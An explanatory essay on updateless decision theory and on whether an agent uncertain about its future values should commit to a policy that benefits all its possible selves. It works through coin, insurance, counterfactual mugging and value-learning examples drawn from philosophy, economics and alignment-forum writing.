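# Why an agent might fix its policy before it learns its own values

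## The argument and the terms it uses

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. It mostly treats the wants as settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry presents a minimal account of rationality, which concerns whether an agent's attitudes are coherent and leaves aside what the agent ought to desire.

However, an agent may not yet know what it will want. A student choosing a career cannot be sure what she will care about at fifty, and a machine that has to learn its goals by observing people starts out without those goals. Several writers, mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, have argued that such an agent should sometimes fix a rule of conduct before it learns its values. They treat the agent's possible future selves as a group of people with different tastes, who could all do better by making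 a deal than by acting separately. But each of these people appears only after it is too late to make the deal.

### A coin and two worlds

A fair coin flip determines which of two worlds an agent is in. In world L, one unit of effort makes either 10 lollipops or 1 paperclip, and the agent will come to value paperclips. In world P, one unit of effort makes either 10 paperclips or 1 lollipop, and the agent will come to value lollipops. In either world, the agent will value the item it can make fewer of. The agent will learn which world it is in and what it values before it uses its one unit of effort.

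This example is adapted from a sketch in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher's page of brief posts on the Alignment Forum. In Ngo's version, two agents meet in world L, one that wants lollipops and one that wants paperclips. The lollipop agent says that, before it knew which world it was in, it committed to giving up all its resources in P if its counterpart did the same in L. It now wants the paperclip agent's resources in return. The version used here gives both parts to a single agent.

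A *branch* is one way things may turn out, including which values the agent comes to have. Here, each way the coin can land is a branch. A *possible self* is the agent with one particular set of values, so this agent has two, a paperclip self in L and a lollipop self in P.

| Rule | World L | World P | Expected paperclips | Expected lollipops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Serve whatever I come to value" | 1 paperclip | 1 lollipop | 0.5 | 0.5 |
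| "Trade" | 10 lollipops | 10 paperclips | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns use two terms that need defining. A *utility function* assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The paperclip self's utility function counts paperclips. An *expected value* is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The first rule gives a one-half chance of 1 paperclip and a one-half chance of none, so the expected number is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Under the second rule it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. The standard advice, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

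That advice assumes one utility function, and here there are two. Adding the two columns would require an exchange rate between paperclips and lollipops, and the story doesn't give one. The rules can still be compared, because "trade" has the higher figure in both columns. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off, and on these figures moving from the first rule to the second is one. The *gains from trade* are how much more each possible self expects to get under a joint rule than if each acted alone, which here is 4.5 paperclips for one and 4.5 lollipops for the other. Abram Demski's essay *Geometric UDT* uses the phrase in much the same way, for what rival hypotheses about an agent's true values can gain by cooperating. All of this assumes that the paperclip self has a stake in paperclips that exist only in the branch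 where that self doesn't exist, and much of what follows depends on that assumption.

### Before and after the coin lands

The figures in the table are *ex ante*, meaning they describe how things look before the agent learns its values. A judgement made after it has learned them is *interim*. Economists developed this distinction for groups of people who each hold some private information, such as their own tastes or state of health. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when people's welfare is measured and in whether incentive constraints are taken into account (roughly, the limits that arise because people may misreport what they know). The paper also gives an example in which everyone might vote to reject a rule that is efficient given those constraints.

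Fire insurance shows the difference between the stages. Before the year begins, every homeowner may be glad to pay a premium. At the end of the year, the owners whose houses are still standing would be richer if they hadn't bought the policy, though buying it wasn't a mistake. In *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, Hahn and Yannelis also use a third standpoint, *ex post*, from which all the facts are known. With the coin, the interim and ex post standpoints coincide, since an agent that finds itself wanting paperclips can infer that it is in world L.

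Suppose the coin has put the agent there, wanting paperclips and able to make one with its unit of effort. The "trade" rule tells it to make 10 lollipops instead, which it doesn't value. In return it would have had 10 paperclips in world P, but the coin landed the other way, so those paperclips will never exist. Considering only what it can still bring about, the paperclip self gets 1 paperclip if it ignores the rule and 0 if it follows it. The lollipop self would face the same choice in P, with lollipops and paperclips swapped. The rule therefore looks worse to whichever self exists after the coin toss, even though it looked better for both beforehand.

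This is a case of *dynamic inconsistency*: an earlier self prefers a plan that a later self will prefer to abandon. The more familiar cases come from impatience. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, describes a person who values a reward in inverse proportion to the wait, so that $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two weeks. If both payments are pushed back a year, the $200 becomes nearly twice as attractive as the $100. If both are moved closer, the person prefers the $100. This preference changes with the length of the wait, without any new information, whereas in the coin example new information causes the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* entry covers the broader range of cases in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each choice, on its own, seems well suited to that person's concerns.

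### Acts, policies and commitments

A *policy* is a rule, fixed in advance, that says what to do in every branch, including after the agent has learned its values. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines it formally as a map from observations to actions. The coin example has two branches and two things to make in each, so it allows four policies. Besides the two in the table, the agent could make paperclips in both worlds, for an expected 5.5 paperclips and no lollipops, or lollipops in both worlds, for an expected 5.5 lollipops and no paperclips. Each possible self would like one of these even better than "trade", but that policy would leave the other self with nothing.

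Choosing a whole policy can give a different result from choosing each act separately, even when values are not in dispute. The wiki entry by abramdemski and JoshuaFox gives an example. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that chooses separately for the side it sees has to guess what its counterpart would choose. If it thinks the counterpart would choose $10 with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* dollars from choosing $10 and 20(1 − *p*) from choosing $20, so $10 is better when *p* is above 2/3. Both versions can therefore end up choosing $10. An agent that chooses one policy for both sides of the coin takes $20.

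*Updateless decision theory*, or UDT, builds on this. Wei Dai first set it out in 2009, in the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Its central idea is that an agent should carry out the policy that was best from the standpoint before its observations. Write *U* for utility, *o* for what the agent has observed, *a* for an act, π for a policy and E for expected value. An ordinary agent of the kind that treats its own choice as evidence about the world picks the act that maximises

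E[*U* | *a*, *o*],

the expected utility given the act and the observation. The updateless agent in the later version of the theory picks the policy that maximises

E[*U* | π],

and then performs π(*o*), whatever that policy prescribes for the situation it is in. It still uses the observation, to look up the right line of the policy. What it has dropped is the practice of re-evaluating the policy in the light of the observation.

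A *commitment*, something an agent does now that settles what it will do later, is a more familiar route to the same behaviour. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents updateless reasoning this way and illustrates it with Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller without cash is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who is almost never wrong about people will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once he is safe at the cash machine, he gains nothing by paying. But if he were the sort of person who wouldn't pay, he would still be in the desert, so beforehand he would gladly have bound himself to pay. The post recommends generalising this step by committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An updateless agent behaves as if it had made every such commitment,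 without having to foresee each occasion.

The hitchhiker wants to live and to keep his money throughout, so his policies can be evaluated with one utility function at every stage. The formula for UDT also contains a single *U*. In the coin example, however, the toss determines what the agent will want as well as where it will be, so an agent reasoning from before the toss has no settled *U* to put into the formula. Ngo offered his example while pressing this question, as part of a proposal to let reasoning from the earlier standpoint influence an agent's values as well as its acts.

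### The six claims

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated the idea directly in 2022, in his post "Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency" and the discussion beneath it. He suggested that an agent's present values can be a reasonable compromise among the different versions of itself that may exist later, and that by keeping those values the agent carries out trades that benefit all of those versions. His cases involve people who learn which of several possible situations they are in and then stop caring about the versions of themselves in the others. In the coin example, the possible later versions differ in taste instead, but the proposed remedy has the same structure. The full argument has six claims.

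1. The agent does not know what it will later value.
2. Some joint policy is better, judged ex ante, for every possible self than the policy on which each self serves its own values.
3. The possible selves could agree on one such policy.
4. The gain from that policy exceeds the cost of deciding in ignorance.
5. An agent able to bind or rewrite itself would therefore do so.
6. The later self, having learned its values, should keep the bargain.

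In the coin example, the first claim is true by stipulation. There are two equally likely candidates, and the agent will know for certain which one is right before it has to act. The table is meant to show that the second claim is also true.

The third requires more than the second, because several policies may beat "serve whatever I come to value", and the possible selves may rank them differently. Suppose the agent makes only paperclips in P, as before, but in L puts a fifth of its effort into paperclips and the rest into lollipops. The expected figures are then 5.1 paperclips and 4 lollipops. Both are far above 0.5, so both selves still gain, but the paperclip self prefers this policy to the plain trade, while the lollipop self prefers the plain trade. To agree, the selves must settle on one policy, but they cannot negotiate because at most one of them will ever exist.

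The fourth claim introduces a drawback missing from the example so far. An agent that decides early has less information. If it commits to "make lollipops in L" and then discovers that lollipops are no easier to make there than paperclips, it has to give up a paperclip for only one lollipop. It may also overlook an option that becomes obvious later. But if it waits until after the toss, it no longer has anyone to trade with.

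The fifth claim moves from what would be good for the possible selves to what the agent would do. An agent can bind itself externally, by signing an enforceable contract or handing the decision to a trustee. It can also bind itself internally if it can change its values or its way of choosing, so that the paperclip self in L makes lollipops without reluctance.

The sixth claim applies only when the binding has not worked completely and a self is still free to *renege*, that is, to act on its newly learned values where the earlier bargain required something else. The paperclip self in L may never have agreed to anything. It may only be able to work out what an earlier self would have agreed to, and it has to decide whether that gives it a reason to make 10 lollipops. Someone could accept the first five claims and reject the sixth, just as a person might think it wise to sign a contract and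 equally wise to break it if no court will ever hear the case.

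## Four ways of not knowing one's own values

An agent may not know what it will later value for several reasons, and versions of the coin story illustrate four of them. In the first, the coin has already landed and the agent wants either paperclips or lollipops, but it has not discovered which. In the second, the agent wants something else today, and tomorrow's toss will change what it wants. In the third, the agent wants paperclips however the coin lands. Before the toss it cares about the paperclips in both the heads world and the tails world, but afterwards it cares only about those in the world it is in. In the fourth, the coin landed before anyone built the agent, which has always wanted paperclips but could have started out wanting lollipops.

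The versions differ in who the parties to a bargain are and in whether anyone could have made the bargain in time.

### Undiscovered values

An agent's values are undiscovered if there is a fact about what it values that it has not yet learned. A medical student may say she wants to be a surgeon when she really wants her father's approval. Her *articulated* values, the ones she can state, can differ from her *true* values, the ones she is trying to state. Researchers who ask people about their preferences commonly assume that there are true values to find. According to *Knowing What You Want* (2011), it is an article of faith in that field that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questioning can bring out the underlying values.

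*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives a formal account of how an agent might make such a discovery. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. Each would say they want the orange. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind, for pastries, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni call this *value refinement*, in which the agent specifies more precisely something it already endorses. They distinguish it from an experience that alters the agent's preferences.

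One of their assumptions can be used to test whether an agent is discovering its values or changing them. A rational agent's present valuation of an option must equal the probability-weighted average of the valuations it might reach by thinking further. If the baker thinks half an orange is equally likely to turn out to be worth 2 or 8 to her, she should value it at 5 now. If she expected reflection to raise that figure, she should have raised it already. By this test, someone who can foresee whether her valuation will rise or fall is expecting a change of values rather than a discovery.

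Here the bargain is between the candidate answers, as in Demski's *Geometric UDT*. The student may want to operate or may want approval, and until she knows which, she can pick a plan that serves both reasonably well. But only one candidate is right, so whatever she concedes to the others goes to values she never had, and she needs some reason to concede it.

In his book *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi denies that a person's values always have a single underlying ranking. People often have to choose before they have balanced their values against each other, and a rational choice need only be what he calls *admissible*, a weaker standard than being the best. London and Mohseni report two reasons he gave for why the values may not be balanced. The person may not have had time to work out the balance, or there may be no unique rate of exchange between the values. London and Mohseni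 add that some ethical theories forbid the exchange, as Kant's forbids putting a price on people. More thinking could help a person who only lacked time, but not one whose values have no such rate.

Suppose a doctor has bad news for a patient and scores each option out of 10 for honesty and for compassion. The plain truth gets 10 and 2, a comforting lie gets 0 and 8, and a vague answer gets 4 and 4. Under Levi's procedure, an option is admissible only if it comes out best under some weighting of the two values. With weight *w* on honesty and 1 − *w* on compassion, the truth scores 2 + 8*w*, the lie scores 8 − 8*w* and the vague answer scores 4. The truth comes out best when *w* is above 3/8 and the lie when *w* is below it. The vague answer never comes out best, so it is inadmissible, even though it looks like the compromise. If the doctor has no view about *w*, the truth and the lie are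 both admissible, and she has to use further values to choose between them.

In this kind of conflict, an agent holds all the competing values at once. *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, by Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, describes Swedish social democrats who want to advance their party, the labour unions and their own careers, and may not know how to rank the three. Such a politician can vote with the party on one bill and with the unions on another, and each vote advances one of her aims in the world she lives in. She can compromise this way without caring about possibilities that never came about.

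Sometimes the doctor won't need to trade one value against another. London and Mohseni prove that if an agent's beliefs allow for a version of an option that does best on every value, a closer look at the option has some chance of revealing one. The doctor might find a way to tell the whole truth gently, over two visits, that scores 10 and 8.

### If reflection has no single endpoint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has questioned whether a person's undiscovered values already exist. In an essay on idealized values, he examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value, for instance after gaining full information. If a robot stored its goal in a known place, an observer could read it off, but human beliefs, habits and desires are a tangle. The idealizing process has to turn them into a coherent set of values, and different processes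 may produce different sets.

Just changing the order in which a person meets friends or reads books could leave her with different values, even if she gets to all of them eventually. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks of it as something close to brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will believe that it showed her a better way to live. She cannot decide between these views just by knowing what she would conclude. Under the test drawn from London and Mohseni's assumption, reading the novel would count as a change of values, because she can foresee which way it would move her. But then the dispute is over whether to accept that test.

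One response is to let the person choose how to reflect. But she may be divided about that too, and if her idealized self is to choose, someone must first decide how to idealize her. Requiring that the resulting person approve of the process does not help much, because a process that turned her into a paperclip maximizer could also convince her that the change was right. Carlsmith allows that many routes might converge on similar values, and that partial agreement may be enough for some purposes, since hardly any plausible route ends with her wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. He suggests that people have to make some of these choices for themselves, with no hidden standard for the choices to match.

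If he is right, the probabilities in the bargaining picture can't keep their original meaning. An agent can be 70 per cent sure that it truly wants paperclips only if there is a fact about what it truly wants. Without that fact, the figure has to measure something else, such as how likely the agent is to take the route that leads to wanting paperclips, or how much it trusts the self it would become by taking that route. There is also no fact about which routes should be represented as parties to the bargain, and including a few more egoists could change the terms.

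The case for a policy that is better by every candidate's standard still holds. An agent can reject a rule that is worse by all of those standards without knowing which candidate is true or how much weight each should get. Carlsmith makes a similar point about voting: people who cannot agree on the best procedure may still all reject one that causes everyone to lose horribly. Levi's conflicts also remain, since they never depended on a hidden ranking. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that deciding between conflicting values reduces to deciding where matters are indeterminate. On that account, an agent whose routes of reflection lead to different conclusions is in much the same position as the doctor, with more than one acceptable option and no further fact to settle the choice.

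### Values that will change

Hermerén and colleagues use *value uncertainty* for doubts about how one's values compare at a single time, and *value instability* for changes over time in the ranking of those values or the distance between them. Someone's values can be unstable even if she is always clear about them.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, as he recounts in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). Many new parents say that parenthood changed what they value, and some who were fairly indifferent to raising a child come to value it above almost everything else. A person can know this beforehand. Their present values may favour not having a child while the values they would have as a parent favour adopting, and it isn't obvious which should guide the choice. Emigration raises the same problem, since research by the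 psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that people's values shift to fit the society they move to.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences of this kind *personally transformative*. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she also describes *epistemically transformative* experiences, which teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as what durian tastes like. Having a child may be transformative in both ways. If so, a prospective parent could not work out what parenthood is worth to the person he would become, and would find it hard to represent that person's interests in a bargain.

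In the manuscript of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers several existing solutions, including the Unchanging Utility Solution, on which a person's most basic values never change. If that were always so, adopting a child would only reveal values the person already had. His own proposal, which he summarizes in the Open for Debate post, is to treat a person as a collective of selves with different values. The current self decides for the collective until the next self takes over. It should give some weight to the values of the future selves its decisions affect, and perhaps to those of past selves who made sacrifices for it, though it may give its own values a little extra weight.

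Suppose the current self scores life without a child at 6 and parenthood at 3, while the self who had adopted would score parenthood at 9. If the later self gets a share *s* of the weight, parenthood scores 3(1 − *s*) + 9*s*, or 3 + 6*s*. Without adoption the person's values don't change, so the child-free life still scores 6. Adopting therefore scores higher when *s* is above one-half. This calculation assumes that the two selves' scores are on the same scale. It also needs a value for *s*, and Pettigrew says the duty to other selves leaves a lot of room in setting the weights.

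The parties in his picture are stages of one life that exist one after another in the same branch, so the later self can repay the earlier one. A new parent, for example, can keep up the friendships that mattered before the adoption. But the earlier self decides whether the later self will exist, an advantage that neither of the coin's two selves has over the other. It may also try to constrain the later self, as Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman does when he expects to lose his socialist ideals.

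Someone who foresees a change in their values is not necessarily ignorant of them. Pettigrew's prospective parent, for example, may know quite well what he would come to value. The first claim applies to him only if the change is hard to predict, a case that Hermerén and colleagues call *complex* value instability.

People may also misjudge how much they will change. "The End of History Illusion" (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) drew on more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. Young, middle-aged and older people all predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In one of the studies, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to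 see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

The method has two weaknesses. It compares different people, and it compares predictions with memories, which may exaggerate how much someone has changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues partly addressed the second weakness, for personality, by looking at a separate survey that had measured the same adults about a decade apart. The changes it recorded were close to those their own participants remembered.

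A statistical objection is harder to answer. Suppose a woman rates the importance of security at 5 out of 7 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 7. Her best single prediction is 5, meaning no change, although she is sure she will move by two points. A questionnaire that asks for one prediction would record the same answer for her and for someone who really expects no change. Yet she has good reason to look for a bargain among her possible later selves, while the other person sees nobody to bargain with. The concert prices are better evidence of an illusion, since doubt about their future tastes should lower what people would pay for a future ticket, but the prices were hypothetical and came from a much smaller group.

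### Concern that narrows

An agent's concern narrows when, after an observation, it cares only about the branch it is in, although the content of its values has not changed. Christiano's cases are of this kind.

Suppose a farmer wants only grain, and her river floods in half of all years. In a flood year, a merchant who is very good at predicting people gives 100 sacks to any farmer he believes would have given him 10 in a dry year. Before the season, being that sort of farmer is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 sacks on average. But once the year turns out to be dry, handing over the 10 sacks brings her nothing. The transparent Newcomb problem, in which an agent can see what a predictor has put into two boxes before deciding whether to take both, has a similar structure.

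Whether the farmer's values have changed depends on how one describes them. Let *u* be the number of sacks she has. In spring she ranks policies by

½*u*(flood) + ½*u*(dry),

and in a dry autumn she ranks them by *u*(dry) alone. The usual reading is that she has the same values and better information. She gave the flood a weight of one-half because it might happen, and gives it none now that she knows it didn't. Alternatively, she used to care about two versions of herself and has dropped one of them. Both descriptions predict that she will want to keep her 10 sacks, so the dynamic inconsistency is the same. On the usual reading, though, the first claim is strictly false of her. She has known all along that she would want grain, and was ignorant only of the weather.

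The parties are the farmer in the flood year and the farmer in the dry year. They have the same tastes, so they can disagree only about which of them gets the grain. They can also measure their gains in the same unit, which the paperclip self and the lollipop self could not do.

### Values the agent might have started with

In the remaining case, an agent could have come into existence with other values. A woman who has always loved solitude might have loved company if she had been born with different genes or to different parents. She need not be uncertain about anything. The paperclip machine whose builders tossed a coin is in the same position, since it has always wanted paperclips and knows this.

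The parties are now the actual agent and the agents that might have existed in its place. The expected outcomes are still 5 paperclips and 5 lollipops, since they depend only on the odds of the toss and what each machine would do. But they describe the prospects before either machine existed. The builders did exist then and could have programmed "trade" into whichever machine they made, but they would then have been the ones choosing the policy, for their own reasons.

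In the other three situations, someone exists early enough to make a deal. The medical student can commit herself to a plan before she finds out what she wants, though she already has the values by which she will later judge it. Pettigrew's prospective parent can settle some terms with his future self before he adopts, if he can foresee what that self will be like. The farmer can sign a contract in spring. The paperclip machine has no earlier self to make a deal. By the time it can consider an agreement, it already wants paperclips and the lollipop machine can no longer come to exist, so any bargain between them would have to have been made before anyone existed to make it.

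## Where the gains come from

The second claim is that some joint policy is better for every possible self than *self-service*, the policy of serving whatever the agent comes to value. The coin example's figures, 5 of each item against 0.5, support this claim only if the paperclip self has a stake in paperclips made in world P, where the agent wants lollipops. Without that stake, neither self gains from a bargain.

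### When there is nothing to trade

Give each branch a number *i*, and let pᵢ be its probability. In branch *i* the agent has values vᵢ and performs the act aᵢ. To add up results for different selves, someone also has to give each self a positive weight wᵢ, which puts their values on a common scale. If each self cares only about its own branch, the ex ante total is

Σ pᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(aᵢ),

with one term for each branch. Each act appears in only one term. Changing what the agent does in L alters the L term and leaves the P term as it was, so the sum is largest when each term is as large as possible. The probability and the weight are fixed positive numbers, and they make no difference to which act is best within a branch. That act is the one the self in the branch would have chosen anyway. An agent that acts on its values once it has learned them therefore does as well as an agent that planned everything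 beforehand.

Someone who doubts that the selves' values can be measured on a common scale can drop the weights and consider each self separately. Under self-service, self *i* expects pᵢvᵢ(aᵢ), which is the most any policy could give it, so no self would have a reason to propose a bargain.

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski imagines people building a superintelligent machine after narrowing human values down to two candidates, puppies and rainbows, at even odds. If people value puppies, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 and filling it with rainbows is worth nothing. If they value rainbows, rainbows are worth 100 and puppies nothing. The machine can work out which is right within three seconds of starting up. Always making puppies has an expected value of 45, and always making rainbows has one of 50. Making whichever one people turn out to value has an expected value of ½ × 90 + ½ × 100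 = 95. An updateless machine, which chooses its whole policy in advance, would choose to find out what people value and then act on the answer.

The result depends on two assumptions. The values must be *branch-bound*, meaning that they count only what happens in the branch where the agent holds them. The acts must also be independent, meaning that what the agent does in one branch has no effect on another. Economists add up branches in a similar way for a single person. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, writes expected utility as a sum of separate terms, one for each possible state of the world. He explains that someone who will get one thing if it rains and another if it stays dry never receives both, so there is no need to ask how well they would combine.

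Any gains from trade have to come from a failure of one of the two assumptions.

### Three readings of the coin

In the coin example, nothing made in L can reach P, so the acts are independent. Whether "trade" is an improvement therefore depends on which paperclips the paperclip self cares about.

Suppose the agent's values are branch-bound, meaning that it values only the paperclips made in L. Self-service makes 1 paperclip there and "trade" makes none. The 10 paperclips that "trade" would make in P are worth nothing, because the agent in P doesn't want them. The agent has a one-half chance of ending up in L, so the expected value is 0.5 for self-service and 0 for "trade". The figures are the same for the lollipop self, so "trade" is worse for both selves, before and after the toss.

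An agent that wants to get whatever it turns out to want has this attitude. It has no interest in paperclips as such. Self-service guarantees it one item that it will want, while "trade" guarantees it ten items it doesn't want. The medical student trying to discover her true values may be in this position too.

*Actual-world* values have fixed content and apply to whichever branch turns out to be real. If the value is "more paperclips", a paperclip in P is as good as one in L, even if the agent in P has come to want something else. The original figures assume this reading, and they favour "trade" before the toss but serving itself once the agent knows it is in L.

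These gains matter to the agent before the toss only if it already cares somewhat about the things it may later stop wanting. For example, it might like both paperclips and lollipops now and expect the toss to remove one of the two tastes. That agent has a reason to prefer five of each to half of each, unlike an agent that wants neither yet and wants only to be satisfied later.

*Cross-branch* values also count what would have happened in branches that are not real. A paperclip self with these values that finds itself in L adds the paperclips the agent makes there to those it would have made in P. If both selves serve themselves, the total is 1 + 0 = 1. If both trade, it is 0 + 10 = 10. Learning that the coin put the agent in L doesn't remove the advantage of trading, because these values count the paperclips in P whether or not P is real.

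| Reading | Before the toss: self-service | Before the toss: "trade" | Known to be in L: self-service | Known to be in L: "trade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-bound | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Actual-world | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-branch | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The figures are for the paperclip self. On the cross-branch reading, the figures before the toss are the later totals multiplied by the one-half chance that the agent will come to want paperclips. These match the actual-world figures before the toss, so only the figures after the coin lands distinguish the two readings.

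Cross-branch values preserve the gain, but they don't remove the temptation to renege. The paperclip self could make one paperclip in L while the lollipop self kept the bargain in P and made 10 more. The table below shows the paperclip self's total for each combination.

| | Lollipop self trades | Lollipop self serves itself |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip self trades | 10 | 0 |
| Paperclip self serves itself | 11 | 1 |

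Whatever the lollipop self does, the paperclip self gets one more paperclip by serving itself. The same is true of the lollipop self and lollipops. But if both serve themselves, they get 1 each instead of the 10 they could have had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. The analysis treats the two choices as independent, which may be wrong if the selves reason in the same way.

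A self might also care about unreal branches, but less than about the real one. Let λ be the value it gives a paperclip in P compared with one in L, where λ = 0 makes its values branch-bound and λ = 1 gives the table above. If both trade, the total is 10λ, and if both serve themselves it is 1, so the bargain is better for both when λ exceeds one-tenth. But breaking it still brings exactly one extra paperclip, whatever λ is, so keeping the deal is never the better individual choice, even when λ = 1.

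### Whether values can reach into unreal branches

The contrast between branch-bound and cross-branch values comes from *Geometric UDT*, where Demski calls hypotheses of the two kinds "nice neighbors" and "nosy neighbors". Demski credits the discovery and the name to someone who writes as Diffractor.

Demski argues that nosy values are possible because one world can contain facts about another. A utility function scores a world by what is true in that world, and those truths can include facts about puppies in another world. Someone in the puppy world might simulate the rainbow world in detail, or just think through what would have happened there. If mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics includes good descriptions of both worlds. Demski's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A person who cares about what happens to its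 patterns in the abstract, including patterns that no computer has ever displayed, has nosy values.

This shows that such values are coherent, but not that anyone has them. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, and so does not give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. One reader commented on the essay that "nice" is a bad name for neighbours who don't care whether everyone around them is being tortured. The complaint has some force as a point about ethics, since most people would not think that suffering matters only where somebody minds about it. But concern for everyone in the real world is an actual-world value, and a person can have it without caring about worlds that never came about.

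Even when values extend to what happens in other branches, there may be no gains from trade. Demski's second puppy example has the same payoffs as the first, except that under each hypothesis, the thing people value now counts at full value in both worlds. Always making rainbows is worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, always making puppies is worth 90, and making whatever people turn out to value is still worth 95. An updateless machine that maximised the total would therefore make rainbows in both worlds, whatever it learned about people.

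The total has risen from 95 to 100, but not because of a trade, since the change takes people from 90 to 0 if they really value puppies. No better trade between the two hypotheses is available either, because puppies are equally easy to make in both worlds, and so are rainbows. If the machine made rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, each hypothesis would score exactly what it did before.

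The coin example is different because each world favours the product that the agent there doesn't want. More generally, suppose one unit of effort makes a_L paperclips or b_L lollipops in L, and a_P paperclips or b_P lollipops in P. Starting from self-service, the selves can both gain from shifting some effort if

a_P / b_P > a_L / b_L.

For a mutually beneficial swap to exist, giving up one lollipop has to yield more paperclips in P than in L. Economists call this difference *comparative advantage*. In the coin example, giving up a lollipop yields 10 paperclips in P and 1/10 of a paperclip in L. In Demski's example, it yields the same number in both. The odds of the toss affect a swap's terms but not whether one exists.

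If the coin had given the agent a taste for lollipops in L and paperclips in P, acting on its own values would have produced ten wanted items in either world, and its possible selves would have had nothing to trade. People often grow to like what is plentiful where they live. To the extent that an agent's values form this way, it has less to gain from this kind of bargain than the coin example suggests.

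Demski's readers also disputed whether "always rainbows" is a mistake. One argued that if both hypotheses are indifferent to which world is real, finding out is pointless, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed for the case where the even odds describe people who like puppies and rainbows equally. But if the odds describe uncertainty about a single true answer, Demski argued, the policy is catastrophic if the answer is puppies, and the machine could have avoided this by looking. The reader replied that this distinction disappears if the values are assumed to be nosy. Demski then partly conceded, accepting that the expected-value argument for having a machine learn people's values relies on those values not being nosy. Demski proposes having the hypotheses bargain, so that the machine cannot completely ignore one of them.

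### Someone who can move goods between branches

Even when values are branch-bound, the acts are not independent if an outside party makes the result in one branch depend on what the agent does, or would do, in another.

Insurance is an everyday example. Suppose 100 people own houses worth $100,000 each, and on average one house burns down each year. If everyone pays $1,000 a year into a fund, it can rebuild that house. The money the owner receives after a fire comes from neighbours in the same world whose houses did not burn. For her, the effect is like moving money from the branches where her house survives to the branch where it burns, though no money crosses between branches. This works because the fires are mostly separate events, whereas if one fire destroyed the whole town, nobody would be left to pay.

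The same applies to tastes. If each of a thousand agents tossed its own coin, about half would want paperclips and be good at making lollipops, and the rest would want lollipops and be good at making paperclips. After the tosses, they could swap what they had made and end up with about ten wanted items each, without any prior agreement. If a single toss decides for the whole world, nobody in L has any paperclips to trade.

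A reliable predictor can link branches even then. Vladimir Nesov introduced the best-known example on LessWrong, in the post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent a prize, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Nesov's prize was $10,000. With a prize of $1,000, an agent disposed to pay expects

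½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450,

and an agent disposed to refuse expects nothing. Yet once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. Nesov also closed off the obvious solution. The agent could have signed a contract with a third party under which it would lose $1,000 if it refused to pay. But it first hears of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign.

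Another LessWrong post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asks where the probabilities of one-half in such a calculation come from. These are the probabilities that someone would assign if they knew the rules but not the result of the toss. An agent that has seen the coin land heads has to calculate as if it had not yet seen the result to get $450.

The $450 gain is an average across the two selves. If each self cares only about money in its own branch, the self on heads loses $100 and the self on tails gains $1,000. Counterfactual mugging is therefore a good deal for an agent that cares beforehand about its money in both cases, as the farmer in spring cared about grain in both a flood and a drought. But it does not make every possible self better off, which the second claim requires.

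In a symmetrical version of the problem, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides is certain to end up $900 richer, and an agent that refuses on both gets nothing. Even selves that care only about their own branch are therefore better off under the policy of paying. But each payment earns a prize only on the other side of the coin. A self that refuses while its counterpart would have paid keeps the full $1,000, and one that pays while its counterpart would have refused loses $100. The outcomes are in the same order as in the paperclip table, so this too is a prisoner's dilemma.

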